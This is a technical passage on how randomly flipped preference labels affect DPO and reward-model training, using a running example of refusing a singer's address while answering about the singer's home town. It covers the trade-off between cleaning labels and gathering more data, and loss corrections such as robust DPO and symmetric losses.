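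| Labels | β | Refuses to give the address | Gives the better recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without flips | 1 | 93% | 73% |
| 20% flips | 1 | 48% | 64% |
| 20% flips | 0.57 | 72% | 73% |
| 20% flips | 0.33 | 93% | 85% |

At β = 0.57 the recipe answers are back to normal, but the model gives out the address far too often. At β = 0.33 the refusals are back to normal and the recipe answers are better than before, but the model's KL distance from the reference model on the recipe prompt has more than doubled. That is an improvement only if the reward model's small margins are trustworthy. With the unflipped labels, a β of 0.58 would also give the better recipe 85% of the time, and the model would refuse to give the address 99.6% of the time. Both sets of labels lead to perfect behavior as β approaches zero, but at any β above zero, the unflipped labels give more safety for the same recipe quality.

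*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* reports experiments that support the same conclusion. A smaller β made DPO more stable when the data contained low-quality answers, but DPO remained vulnerable to flipped labels. The proposed fix adds a second parameter that changes how much each pair counts in training.

If safety and helpfulness have separate reward models, the developer can also compensate by changing λ, the weight on safety. In the example above, the developer could raise λ enough to restore both margins, because there is only one safety margin and one helpfulness margin. Flips shrink a safety margin of 4 by much more than a safety margin of 1, so multiplying both by the same λ would not restore both.

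The next example shows that this can move the frontier. One user asks for a singer's home address, and another asks for the singer's home town. Refusing is safer but less helpful in both cases. The developer wants the model to refuse the first request and answer the second.

| Request | Refusing is safer by | Refusing is less helpful by | Model favors refusing if λ is above (without flips) | Model favors refusing if λ is above (20% flips) |
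|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home address | 4 | 2 | 0.333 | 0.428 |
| Home town | 1 | 0.6 | 0.375 | 0.383 |

Without flips, any λ between 0.333 and 0.375 gives the address a negative combined reward and the home town a positive one, relative to refusing. A low β then makes the model withhold the address and name the town almost every time. With flips, the order of the thresholds reverses. As λ rises, the model starts to favor withholding the town before it favors withholding the address, so no λ trains it to do both correctly. Changing β doesn't help, because it affects the strength of a preference but not its direction. This is a small example of the limit hypothesis, with purely random errors and unlimited data.

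The outcome depends on how the developer combines the two goals. Suppose the developer instead uses DPO with a weighted sum of a safety loss and a helpfulness loss, and every pair has both kinds of label. The best fit is then a weighted average of two probabilities. Flips at the same rate in both sets of labels move this average toward one half but not past it, so the preferred answer at every λ stays the same. The thresholds are 0.44 for the address and 0.39 for the town, with or without flips. This method therefore can't learn the right behavior on these two requests even from perfect labels, and removing random flips wouldn't change that.

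### Three answers that no reward can fit

Random flips cause another problem when a prompt has more than two answers. Suppose answers A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. With 20% flips, the labels give a margin of 0.57 between A and B, and the same between B and C. The margin between A and C should then be 1.14, but the labels comparing A and C directly give 0.99, so no set of three rewards fits all three comparisons.

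The fitted rewards are a compromise that depends on which pairs are in the data. The fitted margin between A and C is 1.14 if annotators compare only neighbors, 0.99 if they compare only A with C, and about 1.04 if all three pairs are equally common. Temperature noise doesn't cause this problem, because dividing three consistent margins by ω leaves them consistent.

A difference of 15% may not matter much, but it grows with the distance between the answers. With five answers spaced 1 point apart, comparisons between neighbors put the best answer 2.28 points above the worst, while direct comparisons put it 1.32 points above. If a sixth answer is another point worse than the fifth, and annotators only ever compare it with the best answer, its learned reward is 1.36 points below the best. The model would then rank it above the fifth answer, even though the fifth is better. Random flips preserve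 the order within each compared pair, but they can reverse the order of two answers that annotators never compare directly.

Other work finds that rewards depend on the choice of pairs even without label errors. Munos and colleagues show that a reward model fitted to unlimited data still depends on which model wrote the answers. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) constructs a case with three answers and a model too simple to represent the true reward. Depending on how often each pair appears in the data, DPO can improve the model, make it worse or leave it unchanged. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) proves that the best model under the DPO loss depends on the distributions of chosen and rejected answers, so DPO can give very different results from training with a separate reward model.

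Cleaning by pruning changes the mix of pairs as well as the error rate, so its effect may come from either. If annotators mostly compare answers of similar quality, nearly all margins are small and random flips shrink them by nearly the same factor, so lowering β nearly undoes the flips.

### When the order is enough

Some uses of a reward model depend only on how it ranks the answers. For example, a developer might generate 16 answers to each prompt and show the user the one with the highest reward. Sun and colleagues call the property this requires order consistency. The learned reward can be any increasing function of the true reward, because any such function keeps the answers in the same order. If flipped labels don't change that order, a reward model trained on them picks the same answer as one trained on clean labels, so cleaning makes no difference.

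A model can also be trained to learn only which answer people prefer, not how strongly they prefer it. Alongside the DPO loss, Liang and colleagues use a symmetric loss that is lowest when the model is fully confident in the answer more than half of annotators prefer. Random flips don't change which answer the majority prefers, so they don't change that loss's best fit. But the symmetric loss trains the model to treat a 55% preference like a 98% one. Liang and colleagues keep a small share of the DPO loss partly so that the model doesn't simply override minority preferences.

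The size of the margins also matters when a model is trained with a KL penalty, because training balances them against the reference model's probabilities. In the singer pair, with a true margin of 2 and a β of 1, the refusal was 1.8 times as likely as the address. With 20% of the labels flipped, the learned margin is 0.99. The reward model still ranks the refusal first, but the language model's most likely answer is now the address, which is 1.5 times as likely as the refusal.

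*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) shows a similar effect in a simulation with 100 actions and 500,000 training examples. The starting distribution had two peaks, one of them among actions with low rewards. Conservative DPO, trained on labels that gave the strength of each preference, matched those preferences accurately, but its most likely action was still in the low-reward region because accurate margins weren't large enough to overcome the starting distribution. Ordinary DPO treated each preference as certain. This exaggerated the margins and shifted probability to the high-reward actions. A lower β would also have given the rewards more weight.

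### How cleaning can remove useful regularization

If errors can act as regularization, removing them can leave a model with too little regularization. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues consider a pair of answers where everyone prefers the same one. The Bradley-Terry model gives a probability of 100% only with an infinite margin, and an infinite margin divided by any β is still infinite. The best DPO solution therefore never gives the losing answer, even if the reference model gives it often and the developer sets a high β. The KL penalty gets weaker as preferences become more consistent, and it has no effect on a perfectly consistent pair.

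Cleaning can push a dataset toward this extreme. Suppose that 80% of annotators prefer one answer, and the developer replaces every label with the majority's choice. The best margin then rises from 1.39 to infinity. By the formula for temperature noise, relabeling every pair with its better answer is the same as letting ω approach zero, which is the same as letting β approach zero. Along with any errors, the relabeling removes information about how strongly people prefer one answer to the other.

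Small samples create the same problem without any cleaning. Three annotators who each prefer the better answer 80% of the time will all agree on it in 51% of cases, and a pair with only one label always looks unanimous. In practice, margins stay finite partly because developers stop training early. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also point out that separately trained reward models usually underfit unanimous preferences, which keeps the final model closer to the reference model. DPO has no separate reward model, so it loses this protection. IPO was designed to keep it. Even if everyone agrees, the best value of h is 1 / (2β), which is finite and still depends on β.

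A developer who cleans the labels but keeps the old settings may therefore get a worse model, even if every correction was right. Adding regularization back fixes this. With unlimited data, 80/20 smoothing on the correct labels has exactly the same effect as 20% random flips, so removing random flips can't lower the frontier if the developer can also tune smoothing. Getting the results of clean labels from flipped ones requires something like the loss correction of Ray Chowdhury and colleagues, which amounts to smoothing by a negative amount. Changing β or applying ordinary smoothing isn't enough.

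## What random errors cost when data are limited

In a finite dataset, random flips can change which answer most annotators seem to prefer. With unlimited labels, they would only shrink the learned margins. Suppose annotators prefer one of two answers 55% of the time, a borderline case with a true margin of 0.2. In a sample of 25 labels, the majority favors the less popular answer about 31% of the time by chance alone. With 20% random flips, this happens 38% of the time. Retuning β can't correct the mistake. Cleaner labels and more labels both make it less likely, which raises the question of how many additional labels would help as much as a given amount of cleaning.

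### The exchange rate between flips and data

For a single pair of answers, each label can be scored +1 if it favors answer A and −1 if it favors B. If annotators prefer A with probability P, the expected average score is 2P − 1, and randomly flipping each label with probability ε multiplies that by 1 − 2ε. When the preference is close, the chance variation in the average of n labels is about 1/√n, with or without flips. To restore the ratio of the expected average to its chance variation, √n has to grow by a factor of 1 / (1 − 2ε), so n has to grow by a factor of 1 / (1 − 2ε)².

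Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the same factor limits the error of a whole model. Their theorem covers DPO with a loss corrected for random flips, and it bounds the difference in average reward between the best possible model and the trained one:

reward gap ≤ C × 1 / (1 − 2ε) × √(d / n)

Here n is the number of preference pairs, d is the number of parameters that training adjusts, and C collects everything that doesn't depend on the flip rate ε or the amount of data. Four times as much data halves the bound. If ε rises, n must grow in proportion to 1 / (1 − 2ε)² to keep the same guarantee.

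| Flip rate | Bound on the error, same data | Data needed for the same guarantee | Clean pairs that 100,000 noisy pairs are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 100,000 |
| 10% | 1.25 times | 1.6 times | 64,000 |
| 20% | 1.7 times | 2.8 times | 36,000 |
| 30% | 2.5 times | 6.3 times | 16,000 |
| 40% | 5 times | 25 times | 4,000 |

These figures compare two theoretical upper bounds rather than measured results. A real model's gap may be much smaller than the theorem's bound, so the flips may do more or less harm than the ratio of the bounds suggests. The proof assumes that the developer knows the flip rate, that the reference model's answers are varied enough to learn from, and that the model is log-linear, which for a language model means training only the last layer.

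The penalty β is part of C. The bound becomes useless if β is close to zero or very large, so the best value lies in between. But the same flip factor multiplies the bound at every β, so the β that minimizes it is the same for clean and noisy labels. Retuning β therefore can't make up for the flips. The corrected loss has already restored the size of the margins on average, and the remaining error comes from having too few labels.

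Ordinary DPO has both problems. More data reduce the sampling error but don't correct the learned margins, which stay too small. The exchange rate in the table applies only to developers who also correct the loss, or who need to know only which answer is better.

### Clear cases need few extra labels

The same rate of random flips can require a few extra labels or hundreds to identify the preferred answer, depending on how close the preference is. When annotators prefer an answer 98% of the time, one clean label identifies it with 98% confidence. With 20% of labels flipped at random, reaching at least 95% confidence takes a majority vote of seven. When annotators prefer an answer only 55% of the time, 95% confidence takes about 270 clean labels, or 750 at the same flip rate.

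Im and Li prove a related result for models trained for a limited number of steps with DPO, IPO or a similar loss, with no correction for flips. They treat the model's internal representation of each prompt as a point on a sphere. Prompts where one response is right cluster around one direction, and prompts where the opposite response is right cluster around another. The parameter γ measures how tight the clusters are. If the angle between them is large enough, the model ranks almost all new pairs correctly as long as

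ε ≤ ½ − constant × (2 + γ) / γ × √(log N / N)

where N is the number of training pairs. The subtracted term shows how far below one half the flip rate has to stay. Raising N from 200 to 2,000 makes this term 2.6 times smaller. Loosening the clusters from γ = 2 to γ = 1/8 makes it 8.5 times larger, and it would take more than 70 times as many pairs to make up for that. Well-separated preferences can therefore tolerate flip rates almost up to one half, while poorly separated ones can't unless the dataset is very large. The guarantee covers only the direction of each learned margin, so a model can satisfy it and still have margins too small to overcome the reference model.

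Im and Li tested the theory by training Llama-3.1-8B to distinguish statements that express a particular behavior from statements that don't. They flipped up to 50% of the labels and averaged ten runs at each flip rate. For "willingness to make acausal trades", a form of cooperation between agents that can't communicate, the average representations of the two kinds of statement were 18.3 units apart. For "desire to remove safety precautions", they were only 5.1 units apart, and accuracy began its steady decline at a lower flip rate.

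The distance also depends on the model. For the safety behavior, it was 3.3 in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and 7.2 in an instruction-tuned version of the 8-billion-parameter model. The instruction-tuned model was the most robust to flipped labels, and the smallest model was the least.

This suggests that random flips do little harm to refusals in clear cases. A model probably represents a request for a singer's home address very differently from a request for a pancake recipe, so scattered errors won't make it confuse the two. Requests for the singer's address and home town are much closer together, as are a violent request and a question about how to kill a frozen program. A developer who wants the model to refuse one request in each pair and answer the other needs many labels for similar cases, and random flips raise that number further. The flips would then mainly cause more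 over-refusal at a given level of safety, or less safety at a given rate of over-refusal. This is an inference from the theory, since Im and Li tested how models classify statements, not which requests they refuse.

### What reward models lose

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, randomly flipped labels in four public preference datasets and trained four kinds of reward model on them, with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. With 30% of the labels flipped, the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy, depending on the model and the dataset, although the paper describes accuracy as unaffected until flips reach 30 to 40%. Percentages of best accuracy also understate the loss, because guessing already gives 50% accuracy. A reward model whose accuracy falls from 70% to 63% keeps 90% of its accuracy but loses about a third of its advantage over guessing.

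The largest loss was on HH-RLHF, which probably had many wrong labels to begin with. If 25% of its labels were already wrong at random, flipping a random 30% of all labels would raise the share of wrong labels to only 40%, because some flips would correct existing errors. Under the robust-DPO bound, the data needed would still rise from 4 to 25 times the amount needed with clean labels. Shen and colleagues also suspect that HH-RLHF was noisier to begin with, because added flips pushed predictions toward 50% faster than on some of the other datasets.

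Flips did improve one measure, calibration error, which is the average gap between the probabilities a model predicts and how often the predicted outcomes occur. For reward models trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset of chat answers rated by a language model, calibration error fell from 0.183 without added flips to 0.086 with 30% of labels flipped. The reward models had been overconfident, and the flips made their predictions more cautious, as extra regularization would. But a model that always predicts 50% has a calibration error of zero and is useless for choosing between answers.

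Shen and colleagues also varied the amount of data, which allows a rough check of the equivalence between flipped labels and lost data. On PKU-SafeRLHF, each doubling of the data raised accuracy by 2.4 to 4.7%, depending on the model. A flip rate of 30% should be like dividing the data by 6.25, or halving it about 2.6 times, which would lower accuracy by 6 to 12%. The measured drop was 6 to 15%.

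The ranges are similar, but the individual models do not follow the same pattern. Larger models gained less from extra data, yet the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model lost the most from flips, at 15%. Larger models should have lost less if flips acted only like a shortage of data. They may memorize wrong labels more easily, which would make flips worse for them than a shortage of data alone.

In a more recent test, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026, *Beyond Binary Preferences*) trained reward models on about 8,700 answer pairs from HelpSteer2, where annotators rated how strongly they preferred one answer over the other on a seven-point scale from −3 to +3. Their training method learns the boundaries between the seven ratings. They replaced some ratings with random draws from the scale and measured accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better.

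Replacing a rating with a random one reverses the preference three times out of seven and turns it into a tie once out of seven. If a tie counts as half a reversal, replacing half of the ratings corresponds to flipping 25% of the preferences.

| Ratings replaced | Equivalent flip rate | Safety accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 89.7% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 12.5% | 88.5% | 80.4% |
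| 50% | 25% | 87.8% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 37.5% | 74.3% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 50% | 48.0% | 53.2% |

Safety accuracy fell by only 2 points as the equivalent flip rate rose to 25%, then by another 13.5 points as it rose to 37.5%. Between those two rates, the data requirement in the robust-DPO bound rises from 4 to 16 times the amount needed with clean labels. Afsharrad and colleagues suggest that safety preferences have a clearer signal than others, which would fit Im and Li's theory. But a single accuracy score can't show whether accuracy fell more on borderline cases than on clear ones.

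Differences of about 4 points in these results may also be due to chance. In another test, Afsharrad and colleagues moved ratings up or down by one level, which never reverses a preference. Average accuracy was 80.8% when they moved 75% of the ratings and 84.6% when they moved all of them, and the added noise is unlikely to have caused the improvement.

### More noise can call for a higher β

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* relates the number of labels to the best distance from the reference model. In its experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model stands in for human judgment. Smaller reward models learn from M of its labels (600 to 300,000) and then pick the best of up to 8,192 answers to each new prompt. The true reward of the chosen answers rises roughly as √(log M), so each additional label adds less than the one before.

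The same curve still fitted well when temperature noise changed 33.6% of the labels, although for the smallest model the share of variation it explained fell from 99% to 95%. The good fit shows that the curve kept its shape, but noise could still have moved the whole curve down. The shape suggests that noise does less harm in large datasets. If randomly flipping 30% of the labels is like dividing the amount of data by 6.25, then √(log M) falls by about 8% for 300,000 labels, from 3.55 to 3.28, and by about 16% for 600 labels.

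The theory also implies that the KL distance from the reference model should grow in step with log M. With fewer labels, the reward model is less reliable, and moving further from the reference model mostly exploits its mistakes. Under the same assumption about 30% flips, the best KL distance falls by log 6.25, or about 1.8. The paper doesn't derive this figure, and its theory covers temperature noise, but the direction of the change matters when retuning β. Lowering β helps restore the margins that flips shrink, but with limited data, flips also make those margins less trustworthy, which is a reason to raise β and stay closer to the reference model. The flip rate alone therefore doesn't determine whether β should go up or down.

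### A dispute about checkable answers

The case for replacing clean labels with a larger number of noisy ones depends on errors averaging out. A 2026 dispute about a different training method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, shows when they do. In this method, a model makes several attempts at a problem, usually in math or programming. A program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, and training makes the attempts with above-average rewards more likely. The method doesn't use preference pairs, but a wrong reference answer or a faulty checker causes problems similar to those from mislabeled pairs.

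In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) found no safe level of noise. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen math model and replaced reference answers with wrong answers that the model had produced. Accuracy was 1.5% lower than with clean data when 10% of the answers were wrong, and 9.8% lower when all were wrong.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* They replaced correct answers with the model's most common wrong answer. With up to 30% of answers wrong, most of the seven combinations of model and subject scored close to what they did with clean data. Qwen models tolerated up to 70% wrong answers in math and science. Llama models in those subjects, and Qwen models on graph problems, got worse starting at 50%.

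Both teams used fixed wrong answers taken from the model's own mistakes, so the type of noise doesn't explain much of the disagreement. Part of the disagreement may be over how large a drop counts as a loss. If a model answers 80% of 500 questions correctly, its score has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so a drop of 1.5% on one such test could easily be read as no change. Zhu and Kang have stronger evidence than that single drop, because accuracy kept falling as they added more noise.

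The studies may also differ in how much noise their data actually contained, because a dataset that hasn't been checked can contain less noise than reported. When Zhu and Kang rechecked an older collection of supposedly wrong answers, they removed 16.4% of it, mostly because the answers were correct but didn't match the reference answer. The choice of problems matters too, and Rahman and colleagues kept only those that the model solved at least once, but not every time, in 16 attempts.

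*Rate or Fate?* (2026) takes a perfect checker for Python programs and reverses its verdicts at random, independently for each attempt. If 20% of verdicts are reversed, a correct attempt receives an average reward of 0.8 and an incorrect one receives 0.2. Correct attempts therefore receive a higher reward on average on every problem, and the errors average out over more attempts.

A fixed wrong answer does not average out, because every attempt that repeats it receives a reward of 1 and every correct attempt receives 0, however often the problem comes up. In Zhu and Kang's experiment, the model received 149% more reward with entirely wrong answers than with correct ones, because it already tended to give those wrong answers, and training then reinforced its existing mistakes.

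*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) suggests how much noise is tolerable when it affects the rewards for groups of attempts. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model scored within 1 point of the clean result of 89.0% at noise rates from 5 to 20%, 1.4 points below it at 25%, and 2 points below it at 30%. The researchers warn that failing to find a significant difference at low noise doesn't prove that there is none. How much noise is tolerable also depends on the measure. At 40% noise, the model solved 76% of problems on the first attempt, compared with 82% at 15% noise, but it solved as many within 16 attempts as a model trained without noise.

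Real mistakes can be more harmful than these random ones. Zhu and Kang found errors in 62% of 600 training examples for translating questions into database queries, and corrected them. Across five models, training on the original examples gave 5.7 to 12.1% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones. Ambiguous questions caused many of the errors, so similar questions could easily have led annotators to the same mistake. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, cites work on whether a checker's errors are independent even among attempts at the same problem.

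If a preference label has been flipped at random, going through the data again only repeats the error. But the errors on different pairs are independent, so they average out if the dataset contains many similar pairs. Common kinds of request therefore benefit much more from this averaging than rare ones.

### Cleaning labels or buying more

When label flips are random and the developer corrects the loss for them, cleaning labels and buying more data have much the same effect. By the robust-DPO bound, removing all errors from 100,000 pairs with a 20% flip rate helps as much as buying 178,000 more pairs of the same quality, so a label from an expert who never makes mistakes is worth 2.8 labels from crowdworkers who are wrong 20% of the time.

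Asking crowdworkers to label the same pairs again usually helps less than asking them to label new ones. Suppose three workers label each of 100,000 pairs, and the developer keeps the majority's choice. The error rate falls from 20% to 10.4%, and the dataset is equivalent to about 63,000 clean pairs. Using the same 300,000 labels on 300,000 different pairs gives a dataset equivalent to 108,000 clean pairs, even though a fifth of its labels are still wrong. This assumes that new prompts and answers cost little, which is often true when a model writes the answers.

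In a dataset of fixed size, randomly flipped labels can lower the safety-helpfulness frontier by obscuring which answer is better in borderline cases. Correcting those labels can recover the loss, which retuning can't do. Adding data also raises the frontier again, though it wouldn't if the prompts or the model were the limit.

The new data have to cover the right cases, though. More pairs about pancakes won't teach a model the difference between a singer's home town and home address. In experiments by Shen and colleagues, 10,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF produced better reward models for safety than 140,000 pairs from HH-RLHF. The datasets differ in their prompts and answers as well as their error rates, so the result can't be attributed to cleaner labels alone. If a developer has only a few hundred real examples of a rare but dangerous kind of request and can't easily get more, having experts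 check those labels may be the only practical way to reduce the error.

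## Correcting the loss for a known error rate

Developers who know how often labels are wrong can build that rate into the training loss, even if they don't know which ones are wrong. The technique comes from supervised learning, where a model learns to sort inputs into classes. Patrini, Rozza and colleagues developed two versions of it for neural networks in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016). Both use a transition matrix, a table of the probabilities that each true label is recorded as each possible label.

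### Backward and forward correction

Suppose annotators sort requests into harmful and harmless ones. They mistake 10% of the harmful requests for harmless and 30% of the harmless requests for harmful, which gives this transition matrix:

| True label | Recorded as harmful | Recorded as harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Harmless | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Backward correction multiplies the losses by the inverse of the matrix. If L(harmful) and L(harmless) are the ordinary losses for the two labels, the corrected losses are

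recorded as harmful: 1.17 × L(harmful) − 0.17 × L(harmless)

recorded as harmless: 1.5 × L(harmless) − 0.5 × L(harmful)

Suppose a model assigns a harmful request an 80% probability of being harmful. The ordinary loss with the right label is 0.22. The corrected loss is −0.01 if the annotators labeled the request correctly and 2.30 if they did not. They label it correctly 90% of the time, so the corrected loss also averages 0.22. The two losses match in this way for any prediction, so every model's average corrected loss equals its average ordinary loss on error-free labels.

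Forward correction changes the predictions instead. It multiplies the model's probabilities by the matrix to predict the recorded label. For this request, the predicted probability of a "harmful" label is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 78%, and training compares that figure with the recorded label. If a request is certainly harmful, 90% of its recorded labels will be "harmful", and the model matches that rate by predicting 100%. The guarantee is weaker than for backward correction. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the best fit is the same as on clean labels, but other models' losses can differ from their losses on clean labels.

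Without correction, the classifier learns to predict the recorded labels. A borderline request that is harmful with probability p is labeled "harmful" with probability 0.3 + 0.6p, which exceeds one half when p exceeds one third. The classifier therefore flags too many harmless requests. But it still ranks requests in the same order, so raising the threshold from 50% to 60% fixes the problem. In signal detection terms, these errors change the criterion but not d′, as long as there is enough data.

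Patrini and colleagues tested both corrections on images and text. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, they changed 60% of the labels on five of the ten digits to a similar-looking digit. Accuracy was 53% without correction, 93% with backward correction and 97% with forward correction, compared with 98% on clean labels. At that error rate, most pictures of a 2 are labeled 7, so a model that fits the labels well will call a 2 a 7, and no ordinary regularizer can prevent this. When they changed only 20% of the labels, accuracy was 97.5% without correction and 97.7% with forward correction. So the large gain came from errors that outnumbered the correct labels, which can't happen with random flips at a rate below one half.

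Forward correction gave a much smaller gain on natural errors. On a million photos of clothes, it raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.8%. Training on just 50,000 photos with clean labels gave 75.2%, though with somewhat different training settings. The best result, 80.4%, came from training with forward correction first and then on the clean photos. The gain from correction alone may have been small because a single matrix assumes the same error rates for every photo in a class, while real mistakes depend on the photo.

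### The robust DPO loss

For random flips of preference labels, both error rates in the matrix are ε. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues apply backward correction to DPO, which gives the robust DPO loss:

loss = [(1 − ε) × L(recorded label) − ε × L(reversed label)] / (1 − 2ε)

At ε = 0.2, robust DPO gives the loss for the recorded label a weight of 1.33 and the loss for the reversed label a weight of −0.33. Conservative DPO, which uses label smoothing, gives them weights of 0.8 and 0.2, so it adds some of the reversed label's loss, whereas robust DPO subtracts it.

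The difference matters most once a model has learned a large margin. Suppose annotators would always prefer refusing the singer request, 20% of the labels are flipped, and the margin has reached 3. The table, calculated from the formulas for each loss, shows how strongly each label pushes the margin in its own direction. A positive net push means the margin keeps growing.

| Loss | Push from a correct label | Push from a flipped label | Net push with 20% flips |
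|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.05 | 0.95 | −0.15 |
| Conservative DPO | −0.15 | 0.75 | −0.27 |
| Robust DPO | 0.38 | 1.29 | +0.05 |
| Forward correction | 0.04 | 0.12 | +0.004 |

DPO pushes the margin back down toward its ceiling of 1.39, and conservative DPO pushes it down harder. Robust DPO pushes the margin up, with a net push of 0.05, the same as DPO would have on clean labels. Forward correction also pushes it up, but much more weakly, because it gives little weight to any label that the model confidently contradicts.

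Robust DPO's correction also makes the loss vary more. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues give a formula for the standard deviation of the corrected loss on a pair, which is two thirds of the margin when ε is 0.2 and almost two and a half times the margin when ε is 0.4. The loss also has no lower limit. As the margin for a recorded label grows, DPO's push to widen it fades to zero, but robust DPO's push never falls below 0.33 when ε is 0.2. Flipped labels limit the margin when the data contain many similar pairs, but a model that can memorize a pair with no similar neighbors will keep widening its margin, whether or not the label is right.

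### How robust DPO performs

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues first tested the loss on IMDb movie reviews, where the task is to continue a review in a positive tone and a separate classifier scores the result from 0 to 1. They trained GPT-2 Large on 10,000 pairs and flipped 40% of the labels. Robust DPO scored 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels. DPO on the flipped labels scored 0.88, conservative DPO 0.83 and IPO 0.82. Smoothing helped when they trained a separate reward model instead, raising the score from 0.78 with the unchanged loss to 0.87, while correction raised it to 0.94.

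These scores don't show whether a lower β would have done as well. For IPO, flipping 40% of the labels is equivalent to multiplying β by 5, so its low score may largely reflect a penalty that was too strong. The classifier also measures only how positive a review is, so moving far from the reference model doesn't in itself lower a model's score.

On HH-RLHF, where the true error rate is unknown, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tried four values of ε and kept 0.1, which gave the best accuracy on part of the test set. With Llama 2 7B, robust DPO improved the win rate over the starting model by 51%, compared with 46% for DPO and 39% for conservative DPO. For small margins, correcting for 10% flipped labels is like lowering β by a fifth. Some of the gain may come from tuning, because the comparison uses the best of four ε values for robust DPO but only a single score for DPO.

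A later comparison found no advantage for robust DPO over DPO. In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) flipped some of the labels and gave robust DPO the true flip rate. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 20,000 pairs from each of two datasets and used GPT-4o mini to compare its answers with reference answers for helpfulness. With 40% of the labels flipped, robust DPO beat the reference answers in 79.7% of comparisons on HH-RLHF, and DPO beat them in 79.6%. On UltraFeedback, the figures were 55.2% and 55.5%.

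Short training may explain the tie. At a margin of zero, right and wrong labels produce gradients of equal size under each of these losses, so the losses differ only by a constant factor, which common optimizers such as Adam largely cancel. The losses diverge only as the margins grow, and these models saw each pair once. The tie could also come from an error in the robust DPO loss, which the appendix prints with a plus sign in place of the minus. That would turn correction into smoothing. The appendix also prints conservative DPO with its two weights swapped, which would have trained the model to prefer the rejected answers. The high win rates rule out swapped weights in the actual code, so the plus sign is probably a misprint too.

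### Correction as negative label smoothing

Robust DPO at ε = 0.2 amounts to training on labels of 133% and −33% instead of 100% and 0%. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2022) call this negative label smoothing in *To Smooth or Not?* and prove that, with two classes and equal error rates in both directions, backward and forward correction are both forms of it. For forward correction, this result is best read as a statement about the best fit, since the two losses behave very differently on individual pairs, as the table of pushes shows.

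The formula for combining two rounds of random changes gives the same result. Smoothing at rate s on top of flips at rate ε gives a combined rate of ε + s − 2εs. The smoothing cancels the flips when the combined rate is zero, at s = −ε / (1 − 2ε), which is −0.33 at ε = 0.2.

This partly supports the view that cleaning only changes regularization. Correction uses the same labels, with no information about which are wrong, and is equivalent to label smoothing with a negative smoothing parameter. With unlimited data, a developer who can make that parameter negative can get the same frontier from randomly flipped labels as from clean ones. A developer who can change only β and λ can't always do so, as the example with the singer's address and home town showed. So whether random flips limit the model depends on which settings count as retuning.

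How the developer chose ε also matters. An ε estimated from an audit of the labels adds information about the data, but one chosen by trying several values and keeping the best is just another hyperparameter, and the best value may compensate for a poorly chosen β or too much dropout. A gain from tuning ε is therefore weak evidence that label errors were making the model worse.

Experiments by Wei and colleagues suggest that the best smoothing rate can be far from the rate that would correct for the errors. On Splice, a small two-class dataset with the same error rate in both classes, correcting for 20% errors requires labels of 133% and −33%, or milder ones if smoothing also helps on clean data. Labels of 300% and −200%, and even more extreme ones, gave the best accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, ordinary smoothing did better than theory predicts. With 20% of labels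 wrong, it reached 90.2% accuracy, compared with 89.1% for negative smoothing, 86.5% for the plain loss and 84.9% for forward correction. With 60% wrong, negative smoothing did best of the four, at 77.8%. Training with negative smoothing often settled on poor solutions, so Wei and colleagues also tried starting from a model trained with the plain loss and reported the better result.

### Losses that don't need the error rate

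As the smoothing rate becomes more and more negative, the two-class loss approaches L(recorded label) − L(reversed label), apart from its overall scale. For the logistic loss in DPO, this difference is simply minus the margin. That makes it a symmetric loss, whose values for the two labels add up to a constant K. With flips at rate ε, the average of such a loss is

(1 − ε) × L + ε × (K − L) = (1 − 2ε) × L + εK

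where L is the loss for the true label. Flips rescale the loss and add a constant, so the ranking of models by average loss doesn't change, and the developer doesn't need to know ε. This may be why very negative smoothing rates worked at several different error rates.

Nishimori and colleagues use symmetric losses for preference training. One of them, the sigmoid loss, is 1 / (1 + e^margin). At any margin, a correct label and a flipped one produce gradients of equal size in opposite directions, so the more common label determines the direction of the update. They trained reward models to pick the larger of two handwritten digits, using 100 passes over 10,000 pairs. With 20% of the labels flipped, accuracy was 86% with the sigmoid loss and 74% with the standard logistic loss. The logistic models had probably memorized individual errors.

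In the language model tests with 40% of the preference labels flipped, models trained with the sigmoid loss won 82.1% of comparisons on HH-RLHF and 60.7% on UltraFeedback, 2.5 and 5.2 points more than models trained with DPO. Without added flips, they already led by 1.3 and 3.0 points. That lead could come from errors already in the datasets, or from a β of 0.1 suiting one loss better than the other.

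Training with a symmetric loss doesn't recover how strong a preference is, but Nishimori and colleagues prove that a reward that ranks responses correctly is enough to improve on the reference model. That is a weak guarantee for a developer who has to balance safety against helpfulness.

### When unequal error rates become one

Preference pairs can have two different error rates, as in the example of harmful and harmless requests. Suppose annotators favor the answer on the left. They never err when the left answer is better, but they choose it 40% of the time when the right answer is better. Nishimori and colleagues prove that for a loss based on reward margins, such errors are equivalent to flips at a single rate, the average of the two rates weighted by how often each side is better. If each side is better half the time, that rate is 20%.

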